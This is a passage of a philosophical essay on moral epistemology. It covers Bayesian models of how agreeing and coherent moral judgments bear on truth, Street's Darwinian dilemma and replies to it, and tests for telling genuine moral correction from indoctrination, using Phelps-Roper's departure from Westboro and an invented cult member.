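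Moral judgments can be treated as reports of this kind. Let *A* be the claim that some practice is wrong, and let *E* be the report of someone who judges that it is. Suppose that she would make this report with probability 0.6 if *A* were true and 0.4 if it were false, so she is only slightly better than a coin. Suppose also that *A* was as likely as not before anyone spoke. Bayes' rule gives the probability of *A* after her report:

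P(*A* | *E*) = P(*E* | *A*) P(*A*) / [P(*E* | *A*) P(*A*) + P(*E* | not-*A*) P(not-*A*)]

With these figures it is 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.2) = 0.60. Two reports are independent if, once we know whether *A* is true, we learn nothing more about one report from hearing the other. We can then multiply the probabilities, so two independent reports give 0.36 / (0.36 + 0.16) ≈ 0.69, and three give about 0.77. The table also gives results for reports that are less reliable or depend on one another.

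| Agreeing reports | Independent, 0.6 if true and 0.4 if false | Independent, equally likely either way | Later reports copy the first | Independent, 0.4 if true and 0.6 if false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| 2 | 0.69 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.31 |
| 3 | 0.77 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.23 |
| 10 | 0.98 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.02 |

If ten people agree on a claim, their agreement can make it almost certain, even if each of them is barely better than chance at judging it. If their judgments are unrelated to the truth, their agreement is no evidence for the claim. If they tend to be wrong, each additional person who agrees makes the claim less likely. Someone who knows only that they agree cannot tell which of these cases applies.

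Several judgments by the same person can together support a moral principle. Suppose a woman judges that it is wrong to lie to a court, to a widow and to a friend. If she is a little more likely to make each judgment when a certain principle about lying is true, finding that all three fit the principle should make her more confident of it. But the judgments may not be independent, because she may have been in the same mood or wanted the same answer each time.

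Nobody knows the true figures for moral judgments, and some philosophers doubt that any exist. The calculation is still useful because it separates two questions that Brandt's objection conflates: whether each judgment has some connection with the truth, and whether the judgments have gone wrong together.

### Whether agreement can create credibility

Lewis held that agreement among witnesses adds no credibility unless each witness already has some alone. Laurence BonJour, an American philosopher who at the time defended coherence as the source of all justification, argued against this in 1985. He claimed that if the witnesses are independent, enough agreement will eventually leave truth-telling as the only explanation, even if none deserved any trust beforehand. If BonJour was right, Brandt's demand for initial credibility would be unwarranted, since a person could start with judgments that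 had none and make them credible by fitting them together.

Michael Huemer argued against BonJour in 1997, and the Swedish philosopher Erik Olsson gave a more general proof in 2002. For two reports, it goes like this:

1. Neither report alone changes the probability of *A*. By Bayes' rule, each is then equally likely whether *A* is true or false.
2. The reports are independent, so the probability of getting both is the product of their separate probabilities.
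3. These separate probabilities are the same whether *A* is true or false, so the products are the same too.
4. Getting both reports therefore leaves the probability of *A* where it was.

The second numerical column of the table shows this. Coherence can make judgments more credible if they already have some credibility, but under these conditions it cannot make them credible if they have none.

Defenders of BonJour have questioned the conditions. William Roche reads him as meaning only that a single report leaves the claim as likely as not, rather than leaving its probability unchanged. Suppose a claim starts at 0.1 and one report raises it to 0.5. A second report of the same quality would then raise it to 0.9. But a report that raises a probability from 0.1 to 0.5 has a good deal of credibility in Lewis's sense, so on this reading BonJour and Lewis hardly disagree. Huemer later decided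 that his own refutation was mistaken. He replaced both conditions with others that he found closer to the ideas behind them, and showed that agreement can then add support, though not that it must. Ted Poston thinks the whole difficulty comes from stating the matter in terms of probability, and would measure coherence by how well beliefs explain one another.

Lewis's example has another feature that matters in ethics. His witnesses could have told many different stories, so false witnesses would seldom have told the same one. Suppose there are a hundred equally likely suspects, and each witness names the culprit only one time in ten and otherwise names an innocent person at random. If one witness accuses someone, the probability that the accused is guilty is 10%. If two witnesses name the same person, it is 55%, and if three do, it is 93%.

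Most moral questions that people argue about have only two or three possible answers. Two people who judged a practice by tossing coins would agree half the time. So agreement that a practice is wrong is much less striking than agreement about a culprit. Agreement on something detailed is more striking. If people in two distant countries each listed the circumstances in which one may break a promise, and the lists matched, it would be hard to attribute the match to chance.

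### Neighbours from the same school

Chance is seldom the main rival explanation for moral agreement, since people learn morality from one another. In the table, copied reports add nothing, however many there are. Hardly anyone copies moral views that exactly, but looser influence has almost the same effect.

Suppose everyone in a town went to the same school. The probability that the school taught its pupils to condemn a practice is 0.6 if the practice is wrong and 0.4 if it is not. Nine pupils in ten believe what the school taught, and the tenth believes the opposite. Hearing one inhabitant condemn the practice raises the probability that it is wrong from 0.50 to 0.58, and hearing a second agree raises it to just under 0.60. A thousand more inhabitants who agree cannot raise it above 0.60, because their agreement is only evidence of what the school taught.

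If one visitor agreed, coming from another town where a different school reached its own view with the same reliability, the figure would rise to 0.67; if she disagreed, it would fall to about 0.52. Either way, her judgment adds more evidence than those of all the remaining neighbours, just as Regnault learned more from a thermometer made of different glass than from another copy of the same instrument. This is also a reason, separate from fairness, to value the testimony of people left out of a discussion. If their lives have been different enough, their judgments are less likely to share the majority's errors.

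The same goes for a person's own convictions. A planter's son might have judged that slaves needed masters, that runaways were ungrateful, and that abolitionists were fanatics. Each judgment supported the others, and he may have felt that so many separate convictions could hardly all be wrong. But all three came from one household that lived on slave labour, so in effect he had one source of evidence rather than three. Selective debunking tries to show that an irrelevant influence produced a particular judgment. If it succeeds, that judgment similarly no longer counts as independent support for the others.

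Few moral communities are as closed as this town. Children hear other views from books, friends and grandparents, and some of them have their own reasons for rejecting what their schools taught. In practice, though, nobody can measure how independent two people's judgments are. For example, two philosophers from different continents may seem independent but have had the same teacher.

### More coherent but less probable

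So far the question has been whether more agreement on one claim makes it more probable. Reflective equilibrium is supposed to do something harder, which is to improve a whole set of views. One might hope that a more coherent set of moral views is also more likely to be true.

*Bayesian Epistemology* (Olsson, 2018) recounts an example by Peter Klein and Ted Warfield that casts doubt on whether coherence makes views more credible. A detective believes that a man named Dunnit had a motive for a murder and that several credible witnesses saw him commit it. She also believes that another credible witness saw him two hundred miles away at the time. She then finds good evidence that Dunnit has an identical twin, and concludes that Dunnit did it. Her beliefs now fit together much better, but the new set can't be more likely to be entirely true than the old one, because it contains all the old beliefs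 and adds more.

Olsson answers that we should ask how probable the beliefs are given that the detective holds them. If she believes things only when reliable and independent witnesses report them, each new belief brings new evidence, which can make the longer list more probable than the shorter one was before.

The answer is hard to apply to moral principles. Suppose a woman adopts a principle about lying because it explains her verdicts on the court, the widow and the friend. Her views are now more systematic, but she worked the principle out from those verdicts, so it adds no independent evidence. Her larger set of views is more likely to be wholly true than the smaller one only if the principle has some other support. It might seem plausible to her apart from the three cases, or follow from a theory of why people need to trust one another. Daniels's independence constraint requires support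 of this kind.

In 2002, Olsson asked whether there is any measure of coherence by which the more coherent of two sets of beliefs is always the more probable. He assumed that the beliefs are independent and somewhat reliable, to make the test fair to coherence. Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann proved in 2003 that no such measure exists, and Olsson proved a different version of the result in 2005.

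Bovens and Hartmann assume that all the sources are equally reliable, and they compare sets that were equally likely to be wholly true before anyone reported them. They also assume that the coherence of a set depends only on how probable its claims are, separately and in combination, and not on who reports them. A small example, which is not theirs, shows why no measure can then succeed. Take two sets of three claims:

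| | All three true | One false | Two false | All three false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First set | 10% | 30% | 0% | 60% |
| Second set | 10% | 0% | 90% | 0% |

Suppose someone reports all three claims in each set. If each report has a probability of 0.6 when the claim is true and 0.4 when it is false, the first set is wholly true with probability 0.21 and the second with probability 0.20. With more reliable reports, whose probabilities are 0.9 and 0.1, the order reverses, and the figures are 0.75 for the first set and 0.90 for the second. Very reliable reporters might make one mistake but would hardly ever make two, and a single mistake can be enough for the first set to be wrong. Poor reporters are more likely to make several mistakes, which gives the first set an advantage because it usually takes three mistakes for that set to be wrong.

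A measure of coherence has to rank these sets without taking into account how reliable the reports are. The second set is more probable when the reporters are reliable, and the first is more probable when they are unreliable, so ranking either set higher will be wrong in one of these cases. Ranking them as equally coherent would miss the difference in probability in both.

Olsson's theorem concerns two independent witnesses who say exactly the same thing. Each either always tells the truth or speaks at random, and nobody knows which. Suppose they agree on a surprising claim, with a prior probability of 0.1, or on an unsurprising one, with a prior probability of 0.5. If each witness has an even chance of being a truth-teller, the surprising claim becomes slightly more probable than the unsurprising one, at 0.93 against 0.90. If that chance is only one in ten, the surprising claim is much less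 probable, at 0.33 against 0.60. So we can't tell which claim is more probable after the witnesses agree until we know how likely they are to be truth-tellers.

These theorems rule out a guarantee, but coherence could still be a fallible sign of truth. Olsson reports that in computer simulations by Staffan Angere, the more coherent set was usually also the more probable one, by almost all the established measures. Olsson and Stefan Schubert found that by some measures greater coherence makes it more probable that the sources are reliable, at least in a standard case. That would give someone whose convictions cohere some reason to trust them.

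In most subjects a person can also check how reliable the sources are, as when a detective tests a witness's eyesight. Beisbart and Brun want reflective equilibrium to draw on such knowledge. They accept that some judgments must have credibility of their own, and they leave the question of which ones to theories of perception, memory or intuition. Only the judgments that remain at the end need this credibility, so a person can start with judgments that lack it and discard them along the way. They add that people can probably recognise credibility fairly well, and that anyone who is not a sceptic has to assume this.

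This is a good answer for memory because we can compare some memories with records. A theory of moral intuition would require comparing intuitions with moral truth, which we can access only through other moral judgments. How serious this problem is depends on what moral truth is.

### If there is something to miss

For a moral realist, a person can have fully coherent views and still be wrong, so Brandt's objection threatens realists most. In 2006 the American philosopher Sharon Street strengthened the objection with what she called a Darwinian dilemma. She began from the premise that natural selection has strongly influenced what people value. We tend to think, for example, that we should care for our children before strangers and that we have reason to return favours. Street asked how this influence relates to the independent moral truths that realists believe in, and argued that both possible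 answers are bad for realism.

A realist can say that there is no relation. In that case, selection shaped our judgments without regard to the truth, and it would be an astonishing coincidence if they had ended up near it. Street compares this to setting sail for Bermuda and letting the wind and tides determine the course. In terms of the earlier calculation, we would have been about as likely to make these judgments whether they were true or false, so their agreement would not make them more credible.

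Or the realist can say that selection favoured ancestors who grasped moral truths. Street thinks this is bad science, because a simpler explanation is available. Parents who felt they had reason to look after their children left more descendants than those who did not. This would have happened whether or not the parents were right, so moral truths add nothing to the explanation.

One objection to Street's argument is that people have since corrected what evolution gave them, for example by learning to care about strangers. Street accepts that people reflect on their values, but points out that they can evaluate some values only in light of others, which selection also influenced. If nearly all of their values are distorted, people will be replacing distorted values with other distorted values.

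Richard Boyd, an American philosopher of science, had developed ideas that could support a realist answer in *How to Be a Moral Realist* (1988), long before Street wrote. Boyd observed that scientific methods work only because the theories behind them are roughly right. He thought that science began to advance quickly when people happened to arrive at a theory of matter accurate enough to guide better experiments, whose results then improved the theory. Someone with hopeless theories would have made no progress, however carefully she worked.

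Boyd thought that moral inquiry could improve in the same way. On his view, the good consists of things that meet important human needs, such as health, friendship, cooperation and control over one's own life, and the conditions that help these goods support one another. People have known something about their needs from the start, because hunger and loneliness hurt, and they learn more by acting on that knowledge. For instance, nobody could have known how much people need art until some societies gave at least a few members the leisure to make and enjoy it. Moral views that start out roughly accurate can therefore become more accurate through feedback.

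If Boyd is right about what goodness is, Street's first answer is less of a problem for him. Creatures who had no idea what was good for them would have died out, so it is no coincidence that our judgments are roughly connected to the truth. Street objects that realists who identify moral facts with natural ones had to use their moral judgments to decide *which* natural facts are the moral ones. A nobleman who cared only about honour, for example, would not have chosen facts about human needs. If selection distorted the realists' judgments, it may have distorted the identification as well.

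Boyd's answer seems to me strong for some moral questions and weak for others. Selection gave people good reason to notice that pain is bad for the person who has it, but much less reason to notice that a stranger's pain matters as much as a cousin's. The table shows why this difference matters. People who begin slightly better than chance will get closer to the truth as they collect independent judgments, but if they begin slightly worse than chance about whose needs count, the same procedure will make them more and more confident of a mistake.

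### The coherent Caligula

Street herself concluded that we should give up realism. As a constructivist, she thinks each person's reasons follow from that person's own values together with the facts. On this view, there is no moral truth independent of a person's values for those values to miss. Coherence is then more than evidence that someone's values are on track, because being on track is defined by what those values would imply once made coherent and informed.

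Brandt's objection largely disappears on this view, though people can still misjudge what their own values require, as the headmaster did when he wanted as few lies as possible. The view also makes initial credibility easier to explain, because a person's firm convictions are a reasonable guide to what she values, even if they would be a poor guide to facts that have nothing to do with her.

The drawback is clear in the case of a perfectly coherent Caligula, an example Street takes from the American philosopher Allan Gibbard. This imagined version of the Roman emperor, who was notorious for cruelty, values torturing people for its own sake. He knows all the facts, including how his victims feel, and none of his other values counts against torture. Street accepts that he would have reason to torture and would not be mistaken about his reasons.

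Street tries to make this easier to believe. Real tyrants have conflicting values. They want affection, fear death and make exceptions for their friends, so most of them probably have reasons to stop they fail to see. A Caligula with none of these values would be so unlike us that our intuitions about people may not apply to him. On her view, the rest of us also have every reason to stop him, because our reasons depend on our values, not his.

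These points show that her conclusion would rarely matter in practice, but it is still strange that, on this view, the only objection to the torturer's own reasoning is that we don't share his aims. Kelly and McGrath's random killer raises the same difficulty. A realist can say that the killer is wrong even though he could never discover this from his own outlook, but a constructivist of Street's kind has to say that he is right about his own reasons, if his view of them really does follow from everything he values.

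Some constructivists hope to avoid this. Christine Korsgaard, a Kantian, argues that anyone who values anything must value his own capacity to set ends, because that capacity makes his ends worth pursuing for him. He must then value it in other people too. If so, the coherent Caligula is impossible, because torture would contradict a commitment he has simply by having aims. Street and other critics doubt that the argument works. Caligula may value his own capacity to choose because it is *his*, and it is hard to find a contradiction in that.

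Constructivists also have to say what is true when a person's values do not settle a question. Simulated agents could sometimes reach different equilibria from the same starting point. If neither agent was missing anything, a constructivist has to accept that both were right or that the question had no single answer. Rawls was comfortable leaving this open. It need not trouble a realist either, because two people can each have good evidence for incompatible claims even if only one of the claims is true.

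### Errors that no improvement would remove

Realists think Caligula has missed a fact, while Street thinks he has missed nothing. The British philosopher Simon Blackburn rejects both descriptions. He holds that people who call torture wrong are expressing an attitude of settled opposition to it, not describing a fact. But he thinks they can still say that it is *true* that torture is wrong, that Caligula is mistaken, and that torture would be wrong even if everybody approved of it. The last claim expresses opposition to torture in all circumstances, including when people approve of it. Blackburn calls his project quasi-realism because he aims to earn the right to talk as realists do without believing in their facts.

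So Blackburn can easily condemn Caligula, but it is harder for him to explain how a person can doubt her own moral views. He suggested that a woman who says "I think eating meat is all right, but I may be wrong" is thinking of ways in which her outlook could improve, since on his view she cannot mean that her attitude may fail to match a moral fact. She might become better informed, more imaginative, more consistent or more sympathetic, and she admits that she might then no longer approve of eating meat. On this account, a moral view is mistaken if such an improvement would lead the person to give it up.

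This fits the three kinds of feedback well. From contradictions, consequences or testimony, a person can learn of a way her outlook could be better without comparing her views with a fixed standard. Coherence also has a modest role, since becoming more consistent is one of several kinds of improvement.

Andy Egan found a gap in the account in 2007. Suppose a person has a stable moral belief, one that she would keep through any series of changes she regarded as improvements. If being wrong just means holding a belief that improvement would remove, this belief cannot be wrong. Yet she can think other people's stable beliefs are wrong. Caligula's approval of torture may survive every change he would call an improvement, and she will still say he is mistaken, because she opposes torture. It seems to follow that she is immune from a kind of deep error to which everyone else is exposed, and that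 she can know this without examining any of her beliefs, though Caligula could reason the same way about himself.

Egan did not claim that she could be certain of any particular belief. She rarely knows which of her beliefs are stable, so she may still doubt whether eating meat is all right. But she cannot doubt that whichever beliefs turn out to be stable will be true. It is hard to see what could entitle anyone to such confidence.

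Blackburn replied in 2009 that he was not committed to Egan's conclusion. Egan's argument depends on the premise that a person's belief is true if nothing she would recognise as an improvement could dislodge it. Blackburn treats this premise as a claim to be judged from within a moral outlook. He thinks a decent person would reject it, because people can be too smug or too badly brought up to recognise an improvement. She has seen this happen to others and has no reason to think she is an exception.

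I think the reply succeeds, but it gives up the simple idea that error is whatever a person's own improvements would remove. The person now has to allow that her standards of improvement may be poor, and she can express that doubt only by appealing to better standards she cannot yet describe. A realist will say that she is imagining a moral fact beyond her reach, while Blackburn can say that she is being humble, and that her humility consists partly in what she does about her doubt. A planter who admitted that he might be wrong in this way would still have had no better standard to apply, but he would have had a reason to listen to people, including those he enslaved, who did not share his idea of an improvement.

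## How to tell a correction from a mere change of view

Suppose one planter did listen, came to find slavery monstrous and freed his slaves. He would probably say that he had been blind. But a schoolteacher from Boston who married into a planter's family and came to accept slavery might also say that she had been blind to how the South really lived. Each would judge the old view by the new one, and so conclude that the new one was better.

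Several philosophers have looked for a way to tell a correction from a mere change of view without first describing a perfect morality. Some compare the old view with the new one, while others ask what problem the change solved or how it came about.

### Gains that do not run both ways

People who argue about ethics often ask for criteria. The philosopher Charles Taylor, in *Explanation and Practical Reason*, takes criteria to be considerations that both sides must accept and that are enough to show which side is right. A deep dispute may have no criteria, because one side will reject any consideration strong enough to settle it. Taylor thinks people can often do without criteria, because they can sometimes show that moving from one view to another is a gain without first showing that the second view is true.

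He gives the example of someone who walks into a classroom and seems to see a pink elephant with yellow spots. She rubs her eyes, looks carefully and sees it again. At first she believed only that there might be an elephant, a much safer belief than the one she holds now. She still trusts the second look more, because she knows that rubbing her eyes and paying attention help her see.

Taylor finds the same pattern in self-understanding. Joe is unsure whether he loves Anne because he also resents her and assumes that nobody can love and resent the same person. Once he realizes that people can, he is sure that he loves her. To become unsure again in the same way, he would have to believe again that the two feelings exclude each other, and he could not describe that as clearing up a confusion. On this account, a change is an improvement if it removes a particular error, such as a contradiction,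 a confusion or the neglect of a relevant fact, and nobody could describe the reverse change as removing one.

Taylor's moral example is Pete, who screams at his parents, is arrogant towards his younger siblings and feels cheated. He comes to see that he had assumed, without ever putting it into words, that his family owed him more because he was the eldest. He would never have accepted this as a principle, and he rejects it once he recognises it. Taylor thinks Pete can be confident that he has grown morally.

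Pete has learned something about himself, but it is less clear that this makes his new moral view better. His parents first told a social worker that he felt cheated of his rights, and Pete now says the same. A boy whose parents had simply worn him down might come to say it too. The eldest son of a landed family might recognise the same assumption in himself and decide that it was true. Removing a confusion leaves a person's other convictions in place, and the view he reaches depends partly on them. Similarly, someone who notices a contradiction in his views about dogs and pigs can resolve it in more than one way.

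### Explaining why the old view failed

Alasdair MacIntyre (1977), in *Epistemological crises, dramatic narrative, and the philosophy of science*, starts with ordinary shocks, such as that of a man who believes his employers and colleagues value him highly and is suddenly fired. He could conclude that his employers have lost their minds, or that they never valued him. The second conclusion is better if it also explains why he believed they did. Perhaps his manager praised everybody, and he failed to notice that the promotions went to other people.

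MacIntyre thinks scientists can compare theories in this way too, and Taylor retells his main example. Followers of Aristotle believed that nothing moves unless something is moving it, so they looked for whatever kept a cannonball going after it left the gun. They never found it. Later physicists, following Galileo, held that a moving body needs nothing to keep it going. This view solved the problem and explained why the search had failed. The Aristotelians could not give a similar account of Galileo's success.

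W. Matthews Grant describes how, on MacIntyre's account, someone might rationally leave a whole tradition of thought. The tradition must have problems that its own members recognise and cannot solve. A rival tradition must explain and overcome those problems, and must not be in a similar crisis itself. Members use their old standards to recognise the problems and the rival's standards to explain them, so they never need a neutral standard.

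Taylor applies this kind of reasoning to punishment. In 1757, the French authorities tortured a man to death in public for attacking the king, and people would have brought their children to watch. In Taylor's view, these people thought pain mattered, but they believed that such a crime disturbed an order running through society and the cosmos, which only a terrible punishment could restore. When people stopped believing in that order, they lost their main reason for inflicting so much pain but still had their reason against it.

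This case is persuasive because anyone who wanted to reverse the change would need new grounds for believing in the cosmic order. It is less effective against someone who thinks criminals simply deserve to suffer, because that view doesn't require a theory of the cosmos. Taylor himself says that other grounds contributed to the change, some of them possibly sinister.

People can often give a plausible explanation for a change in their moral views, whichever way the change went. A pacifist who goes to war may say he had been naive about evil, and a soldier who becomes a pacifist may say he had been naive about war. These explanations alone don't show whether either man corrected a mistake. The men would have to identify specific mistakes, such as the pacifist having overlooked what an occupying army would do, or the soldier having believed false reports about the enemy.

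Critics also object that a person who refuses to make the move Taylor recommends isn't necessarily irrational. But Taylor claims only that moving from one view to the other is a gain, whatever turns out to be true. A third view may be better than both, and people who already hold it have no reason to move.

### Progress away from a problem

The philosopher Rahel Jaeggi thinks that societies improve in much the same way as technology. Inventors usually can't measure their progress by the distance left to a goal, as a hiker can on the way to a summit. In *Précis*, a summary of her book *Progress and Regression*, Jaeggi (2025) points out that nobody who worked on the first wheels was trying to build a racing car. Each solution led to new problems, which people solved in turn.

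She takes part of this idea from the British philosopher Philip Kitcher. *A method for moral progress* (Kitcher, 2022) calls it "progress from rather than progress to". In *The Ethical Project* (2011), he suggested that morality began as a way for small groups to reduce the conflicts that arose when members ignored one another's wishes. On this view, a new rule is progress if it deals with such problems better than the old one did. He also explains moral truth through progress, as what people arrive at by taking progressive steps. Kitcher (2023) therefore wants to replace the usual questions about what moral words mean and whether moral facts exist with questions about method.

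Kitcher's later work concentrates on two problems. One is exclusion, where people complain about how others treat them and nobody with power listens. The other is false consciousness, where people do not complain because they have come to accept an arrangement that harms them. To decide whether a complaint is justified, Kitcher recommends discussions that include more of the people concerned, use better information and get participants to engage with one another's perspectives. These discussions should aim for a result everyone can tolerate.

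Jaeggi focuses more on whether a society can learn than on particular complaints. A drought that leaves people hungry is an ordinary problem. If droughts keep returning and the society still builds no storehouses, something is preventing it from learning, which she calls a second-order problem. Similarly, a town council solves one problem when it clears an icy pavement after somebody falls. On Jaeggi's account, it makes progress if it also changes whatever kept pedestrians' complaints from reaching it. She calls a society regressive when it systematically blocks such learning.

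Jaeggi judges a change by how it comes about, not by whether it reaches a result she has chosen beforehand. If a woman woke up able to fly, she says, it would be odd to congratulate her on her progress, because she had learned nothing. In Jaeggi's view, people recognise a crisis when their institutions fail to do what their society has led them to expect, and no outside judge decides what counts as one. So a society that promises equal treatment may go through a crisis over an inequality that people in a caste society would hardly notice.

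But a secret police force can also learn from experience, and use what it learns to arrest more dissidents. Jaeggi can reply that it has learned only to solve a narrow problem, and that by silencing critics it stops the rest of society from learning. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks the critics have something to teach, but the chief of police thinks they don't.

Fuerstein (2025), in *Moral Progress as Liberal Hegemony*, raises the related objection that calling something learning, or the correction of a bias, requires some idea of what is accurate. A person can expand her picture of the world by adding falsehoods to it. Supporters of Donald Trump and of the German party AfD, for example, say experience has taught them that mass immigration was a mistake. Fuerstein thinks they are dangerously wrong and have not learned anything of the kind, but he says so because he believes their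 factual and moral claims are false. He suspects that Jaeggi must rely on such beliefs too.

Fuerstein prefers a view he develops from Dewey. On this view, progress means that people become more satisfied with their society after informed and sympathetic reflection. He admits that the view relies on equality and freedom. He thinks any theory strong enough to support clear verdicts about one society will also imply that some societies are better than others, a ranking Jaeggi hopes to avoid.

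Kitcher's and Jaeggi's accounts therefore both still rely on a moral standard, roughly that everyone's experience should count. Kitcher and Jaeggi could treat it as provisional, since people can discuss how to apply it and may decide, for instance, that small children should have a say through others. But if only an inclusive discussion counts as learning, nobody could learn that some adults should be excluded, so the standard has become fixed.

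Kitcher and Jaeggi could avoid this by defending inclusion as a way of finding errors. People who live differently are less likely to share the same mistakes, so even a king who doesn't believe in equality has a reason to listen to his peasants. This defence is more modest, because the king may learn how hungry they are and still not care.

### When the change alters the judge

The planter and the schoolteacher each used new values to judge old ones. The American philosopher L. A. Paul examined a similar difficulty in *Transformative Experience* (2014). Some experiences change what a person cares about, and she cannot know what they are like until she has them. One of Paul's examples is a chance to become a vampire. Friends who have done it say they would never go back, but they are judging by the values they have as vampires. Her more serious example is having a first child.

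Suppose a woman could give each possible life two scores out of ten, one based on her present values and one on the values she would have as a mother. The scores here are invented, and Paul doubts that anyone could know them in advance.

| | Life without a child | Life with a child |
|---|---|---|
| By her present values | 8 | 5 |
| By the values she would have as a mother | 3 | 9 |

She will probably be glad of whichever life she chooses, so her gladness is poor evidence that she has corrected a mistake. Paul suggests that she can choose by asking whether she wants to discover who she would become. That may help her decide, but afterwards she will still not know whether her values have improved or only changed.

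Someone can also be glad of a change without thinking it was right. A woman who had a baby at sixteen may be unable to wish her son had never been born and still advise her daughter to wait.

Few changes of view replace all of a person's values. Suppose the planter used to defend slavery by saying that his slaves were content. He cared, or at least claimed to care, whether this was true. If he has since learned that they were miserable, his earlier self would also have had to count that against slavery. The schoolteacher may also have cared whether slaves were content. If she accepted slavery because her father-in-law assured her that they were, and she never asked any of them, then her change of view fails by a value she held both before and after it.

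Indoctrination can get past this check because it can leave people's values unchanged while controlling what they learn. Philosophers disagree about what makes teaching indoctrination, but on one common account, it leads people to hold a belief without treating evidence against it as evidence. They may come to see each new objection as a sign that the critic is corrupt, so it seems to confirm what they already believe, and this feels to them like insight.

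To tell a correction from a mere change of view, people can ask whether they would have become convinced even if the new view were false. They will learn more from this than from introspection, which doesn't help much because people are poor judges of what changed their minds.

If a year in a group would convince nearly anyone of its teaching, sound or not, a member's conviction is no evidence that the teaching is sound. Nobody can measure this influence exactly, but people can often tell whether the group they were in welcomed objections.

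### Leaving a church and joining a household

Megan Phelps-Roper, who left the Westboro Baptist Church in 2012, had carried its signs since she was five. By her own account, one argument that moved her concerned a sign demanding the death penalty for gay people. David Abitbol, a Jewish blogger who argued with her on Twitter, pointed out that her mother had once had a child outside marriage and, by an equally strict reading of the Bible, deserved death as well. The church taught that sinners must repent, but her mother could never have repented if someone had executed her. Phelps-Roper could find no answer, and she stopped carrying that sign some time before she left the church.

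For comparison, Daniel is an invented accountant who is also twenty-six. He has always said money does not matter to him, but he works every weekend to earn more. Members of a farming community called the Household are the first to point this out. He is lonely, and they are kind to him. Within a month he has moved in and given them his savings. Their teacher says family affection is a form of vanity, so Daniel stops reading his sister's letters. He is happier than he has ever been, and says he used to be asleep.

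| Test | Phelps-Roper | Daniel |
|---|---|---|
| Does it feel like seeing clearly? | Yes | Yes |
| Does the new view explain what went wrong before? | Yes | Yes |
| Did the change solve a problem? | Yes, a conflict in her beliefs | Yes, his loneliness |
| Did it remove a particular error? | Yes, about repentance and execution | Yes, about money |
| Did critics of the new view get a hearing? | Yes, she lived among them | No |
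| Can the person give up the new view without punishment? | Largely | No, he would lose his home and friends |
| Did the person know the life they gave up? | Yes, for twenty-six years | Yes, for twenty-six years |

The feeling of clarity does not distinguish the two cases, and neither does MacIntyre's test if it only requires an explanation of the old failure. The Household's teaching that Daniel was unhappy because he was vain does explain his unhappiness, but it would explain anything else as well. If his sister writes angrily, she is vain, and if she writes lovingly, she is appealing to his vanity. The man who lost his job had a better explanation because it could have turned out to be false. He could check it by finding out who had got the promotions.

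Taylor's test is more useful if Daniel applies it to one belief at a time. The Household did expose a real inconsistency in how he lived. But he could have removed it by working fewer weekends, and the inconsistency gave him no reason to hand over his savings or ignore his sister. Many indoctrinators probably begin with a true criticism. Phelps-Roper's argument with Abitbol also justified only a small change, which is all she made at first. She needed further reasons to reject the rest of what the church taught.

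Her access to critics distinguishes her case from Daniel's more clearly. While she was changing her mind, she lived with people who thought she was going wrong and could tell her why, and she had defended their views in public. Kumar and May note that both she and her opponents on Twitter were motivated to defend what they already believed. This can be useful in a discussion because each side looks hard for mistakes in the other's case. Daniel has heard what the Household says about his sister, but he has never heard her view of the group or met a former member.

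Phelps-Roper's relatives broke off contact with her when she left, so she no longer hears their side as she once did. This matters less than it would if she had never known their side, but she should still take care not to remember their views as cruder than they were.

What a person gives up by changing their view is harder to interpret. Phelps-Roper doubted what she had been brought up to believe, even though she knew she would lose her family if she followed her doubts. Wishful thinking should have kept her in the church, but she had also made friends outside it, including a man she later married, so she may also have wanted to leave. Daniel gave up a good deal too, but his sacrifices made it harder for him to doubt his new belief, because a man who has given away his savings has a strong motive to think he did so wisely.

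Daniel does as well as Phelps-Roper on the last test in the table, and much better than she did when she first carried a sign, at five, knowing no other way of life. But people can lose their understanding of a life they once knew well. A stricter test is whether each of them can describe what they left in a way that those who stayed would recognise. Phelps-Roper has described her relatives as intelligent and loving people who sincerely believe that they are doing good, whereas Daniel says that his sister wanted to keep him asleep.

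None of these tests would prove that the Household's teaching is false. A child in a strict Quaker community of the 1780s might never have heard a good defence of slavery, and she would still have been right to condemn it. Her conviction alone would have been weak evidence that slavery was wrong, but others could have supplied better. Open discussion does not guarantee a sound conclusion either, since everyone in it may share a mistake.

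The Household's teacher may answer that critics corrupt people, so it is better not to hear them. This would be a real disagreement about how to live, but Daniel does not have to settle it to see what is wrong with the answer. A fraud would give the same advice, and if Daniel follows it, he will stay convinced whether the teacher is wise or not, so he cannot use his conviction to tell which.

He could learn more by moving his savings back into his own account, spending a summer with his sister, and talking to people who have left the Household. If he then chose to return, his belief in the Household would deserve more weight than it does now. If he would have to give up his place there to go, that is one reason its members so seldom change their minds.
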